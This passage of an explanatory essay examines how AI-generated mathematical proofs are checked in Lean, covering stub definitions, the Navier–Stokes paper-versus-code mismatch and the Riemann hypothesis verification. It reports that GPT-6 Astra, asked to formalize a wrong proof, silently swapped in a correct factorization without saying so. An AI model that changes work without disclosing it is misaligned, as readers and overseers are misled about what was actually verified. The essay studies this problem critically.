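| `native_decide` | Lean accepts the answer of a compiled program that the kernel has not checked | List the axioms |
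| A stub definition | A simple stand-in has the name of the real object | Read the definitions |
| An extra hypothesis | The theorem assumes the hard step as a condition | Read the statement |
| Code that interferes with Lean | A file can run programs while it compiles | Export the proof and check it elsewhere |

Stubs and extra hypotheses are the most troublesome because they do not appear in the list of axioms. In *MENTA v6*, posted on Lean's discussion forum in May 2025, González (2025) announced a formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another user quoted a line of the code with a comment that labelled it a stub of the zeta function, which is the function the hypothesis is about.

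An audit can automate most of the other checks. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the software company noze, describes an audit of the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The main files contained no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`. Other files in the repository did contain `sorry`, because they state each theorem with its proof left blank so that a tool called Comparator can test whether the finished proof establishes exactly that statement. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement is the conjecture named in the title.

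### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or break down, in finite time. It released the paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), together with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. A reader could easily conclude that Lean had checked the paper.

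In a test by Anders Hansen's group at the University of Cambridge, Bastounis and colleagues checked two of the paper's estimates against the closest Lean theorems in a fixed version of the code. They asked OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, which took it about three minutes per estimate. They then traced the differences through the paper and the code, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

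The first estimate concerns an equation on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, whereas the Lean theorem uses m + 5. The paper breaks the input into waves of frequency k. With m + 4 derivatives, the strength of the waves falls at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Solving the equation lowers the exponent by one and taking m derivatives lowers it by m, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. The sum of these terms over all frequencies in two dimensions is finite, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a fourth power and therefore needs one more derivative.

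The second estimate limits the effect of pressure when comparing two possible solutions. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and the paper's other results can't be used to remove this extra term. The paper's proof cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary argument instead, possibly because a formal proof can't cite a theorem that nobody has formalized.

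Neither mismatch is an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Two proofs would give the theorem more support, but OpenAI's reply amounts to conceding the group's main point, since formally checking one proof does not verify the other.

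Translating a proof into Lean can hide an error in the original. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked to write the proof in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might have believed the original proof was correct.

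A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result can be expected to make such repairs. The process doesn't reward staying close to the prose, and if the prose is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. So the prose proofs could contain errors even for the roughly 42% of main results in OpenAI's October release that have a formalization. Translating the Lean proof back into prose would help only if someone checked that translation too.

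The study examined only two estimates in a paper of more than 120 pages, so it doesn't measure how often the Lean code and the paper differ. But those two show that the code does not check the paper line by line. Someone who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative estimate has to check the prose.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming a proof he had found with Claude. He released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean code.

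Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes his explanation that it would have been inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". It also reported that Claude's attempts at a readable version came to over 250,000 pages. That figure may be unreliable, because Alpöge later apologized for a joke about it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

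The verdict came within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, declares "full confidence" in the proof. It rests on four checks:

- **The statement is right.** The theorem is Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib 20 months before Alpöge's release, so nobody had tailored it to his proof.
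- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including some that outside programmers had written in other languages.

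The full text, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), also describes two safeguards. Formal arguments that assume set theory show that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, never approve an invalid proof. The checkers also read an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of further tests. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda, a checker written in Rust, took about 28 minutes to accept the proof, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Five files first hit a limit on computing steps in another checker, lean4lean, then passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

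The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but the Russian technology site iXBT reports that Sutherland's log of 22 November showed the kernel still checking the full export. The two accounts may refer to different runs. The discrepancy hardly matters for the conclusion, because several independently written checkers had already accepted the whole proof.

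The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. The library also proves a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, and Sutherland's tests cover that version too. The tests don't cover the broader classes of functions for which mathematicians make the same conjecture. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He has also drafted an explanation of the methods.

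In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay isn't evidence against the proof. The proof could still fail only if Mathlib's definition contains an unnoticed mistake or all the checkers share a flaw, and both seem very unlikely.

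However, Alpöge published no prose proof, so the case provides no evidence about error rates in such proofs. It also avoids the problem with the Navier–Stokes paper, because there is no prose version for the Lean code to contradict.

### How well models formalize mathematics

Formalization used to be very slow. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that it took about one work-week per page of an undergraduate textbook, as cited in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026). Twenty years later, formalizing by hand was not much faster. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof took several days or weeks, even when all the necessary concepts were already in the computer.

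OpenAI's system took 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes result and another 17 to formalize it, according to company figures cited in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. At the 2005 rate, one person would need more than two years to formalize a 120-page paper, even if it were as easy to formalize as a textbook. But OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once. If all of them worked on the formalization, it took about 170,000 agent-hours. Formalization has become much faster, but it may still take a lot of computation.

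Other recent projects are even larger. Bastounis and colleagues cite Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. These projects are selected successes, so we can't infer a success rate from them, but they show that the best systems can produce very long formal proofs when the statement is fixed and clear.

Models have a much worse record at translating whole texts, where they also have to get the definitions and statements right. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its system had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into a library of 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Lean users who examined the library strongly disputed its quality. Meta claimed in its paper that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that in the algebraic geometry folder, the system had succeeded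 only on results already in Mathlib.

These are comments by a few critical readers, not a systematic audit, and models have improved since then. But Meta had used other models to check whether the translations were faithful, and that check missed the errors. Unfaithful translations also caused grading errors in FaithSieve, on a smaller scale.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how often current models correctly translate research-level statements into formal language. Specialists would have to compare a random sample of formal statements, including every new definition, with the original prose. For now, a model's claim to have formalized a theorem is strong evidence that it proved some formal statement, but weaker evidence that the statement matches the theorem.

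### Whether formal checkers are necessary

The argument for formal checkers is that only they can make model-written prose proofs trustworthy, because such proofs still contain errors, people can't read them all, and model graders miss some of the same errors as the models that write the proofs.

Language models still make errors in research mathematics. Three of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs failed in First Proof's October round, as did one of ProofCouncil's. The best models now make few mistakes on school olympiad problems, and errors may become less common in research too. But no current system has a good enough record on research problems to justify accepting its proofs without reading them.

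Reading doesn't scale to the largest proofs. At five seconds a line, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take one person about 12 working years to read. Prose proofs can be nearly as hard to read. In October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, in 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times reports that the company was keeping the proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so other experts could not check the claim.

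A formal proof can drastically reduce how much people have to read, but they still have to read some of it. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check one definition and the definitions it depends on, all of which were already in Mathlib. A theorem about objects that Mathlib lacks requires new definitions, and each of them could contain a mistake like the one with `Close`. Someone who formalizes hundreds of such theorems gives others a lot to read.

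There is good evidence that model graders share blind spots. When graders from three companies agreed unanimously on proofs, about one verdict in 18 still differed from the human one. The systems that translate proofs into Lean are also language models, and the Meta project suggests that they have blind spots about meaning. Formal checking moves the risk of error from the proof to the statement, which is still a large improvement because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

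Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Most accepted mathematics has never been formalized, and mathematicians have good reason to rely on it, because authors explain their work, referees read it, and later researchers notice when a result leads to something false. The same process can work for a model's proof that is short enough to read. In First Proof's June round, three specialists rated ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 essentially flawless, and it would be odd to distrust it only because no program had checked it.

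However, this process depends on someone who understands the proof. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered all the mathematics in his proof. Mathematicians sometimes can't find a qualified reader even for proofs they wrote themselves. In 2020, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked the formalization community to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough, and they confirmed it after half a year.

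How much certainty a reader needs depends on how they will use the proof. A 98% chance that a proof is valid is enough for deciding whether to study it, but not for building many further results on it, since any error would affect them all. A formal proof largely removes that risk, but an unnoticed wrong definition could still affect everything built on it, as Bastounis and colleagues warn about Mathlib. The theorems would still follow from the axioms but would not mean what their users think.

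In practice, formal checkers are necessary for proofs that others will rely on but nobody competent has read, though not for every proof. Counting only formalized results would also penalize whole fields, because little of the research literature is available in Lean.

Another objection is that a checked proof may explain nothing. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was "super excited" that someone had solved the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, said that a traditional paper should give readers a deep understanding of why the result is true. Because the computer accepted the proof, he is confident that it would satisfy him too, but he doesn't understand it yet. In September, a declaration initiated by 25 Fields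 medalists warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could harm mathematics, because solving problems is only a means to understanding.

This is a serious objection to publishing only Lean code, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking. An invalid prose proof can be worse than no explanation, because it may convince readers of a false reason for a true theorem. Knowing that the theorem is correct also makes a better proof more worth looking for. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof greatly, perhaps immediately. Any shorter prose version will need its own check, by careful readers or through a faithful formalization, because the 17 million lines of Lean verify only the original argument.
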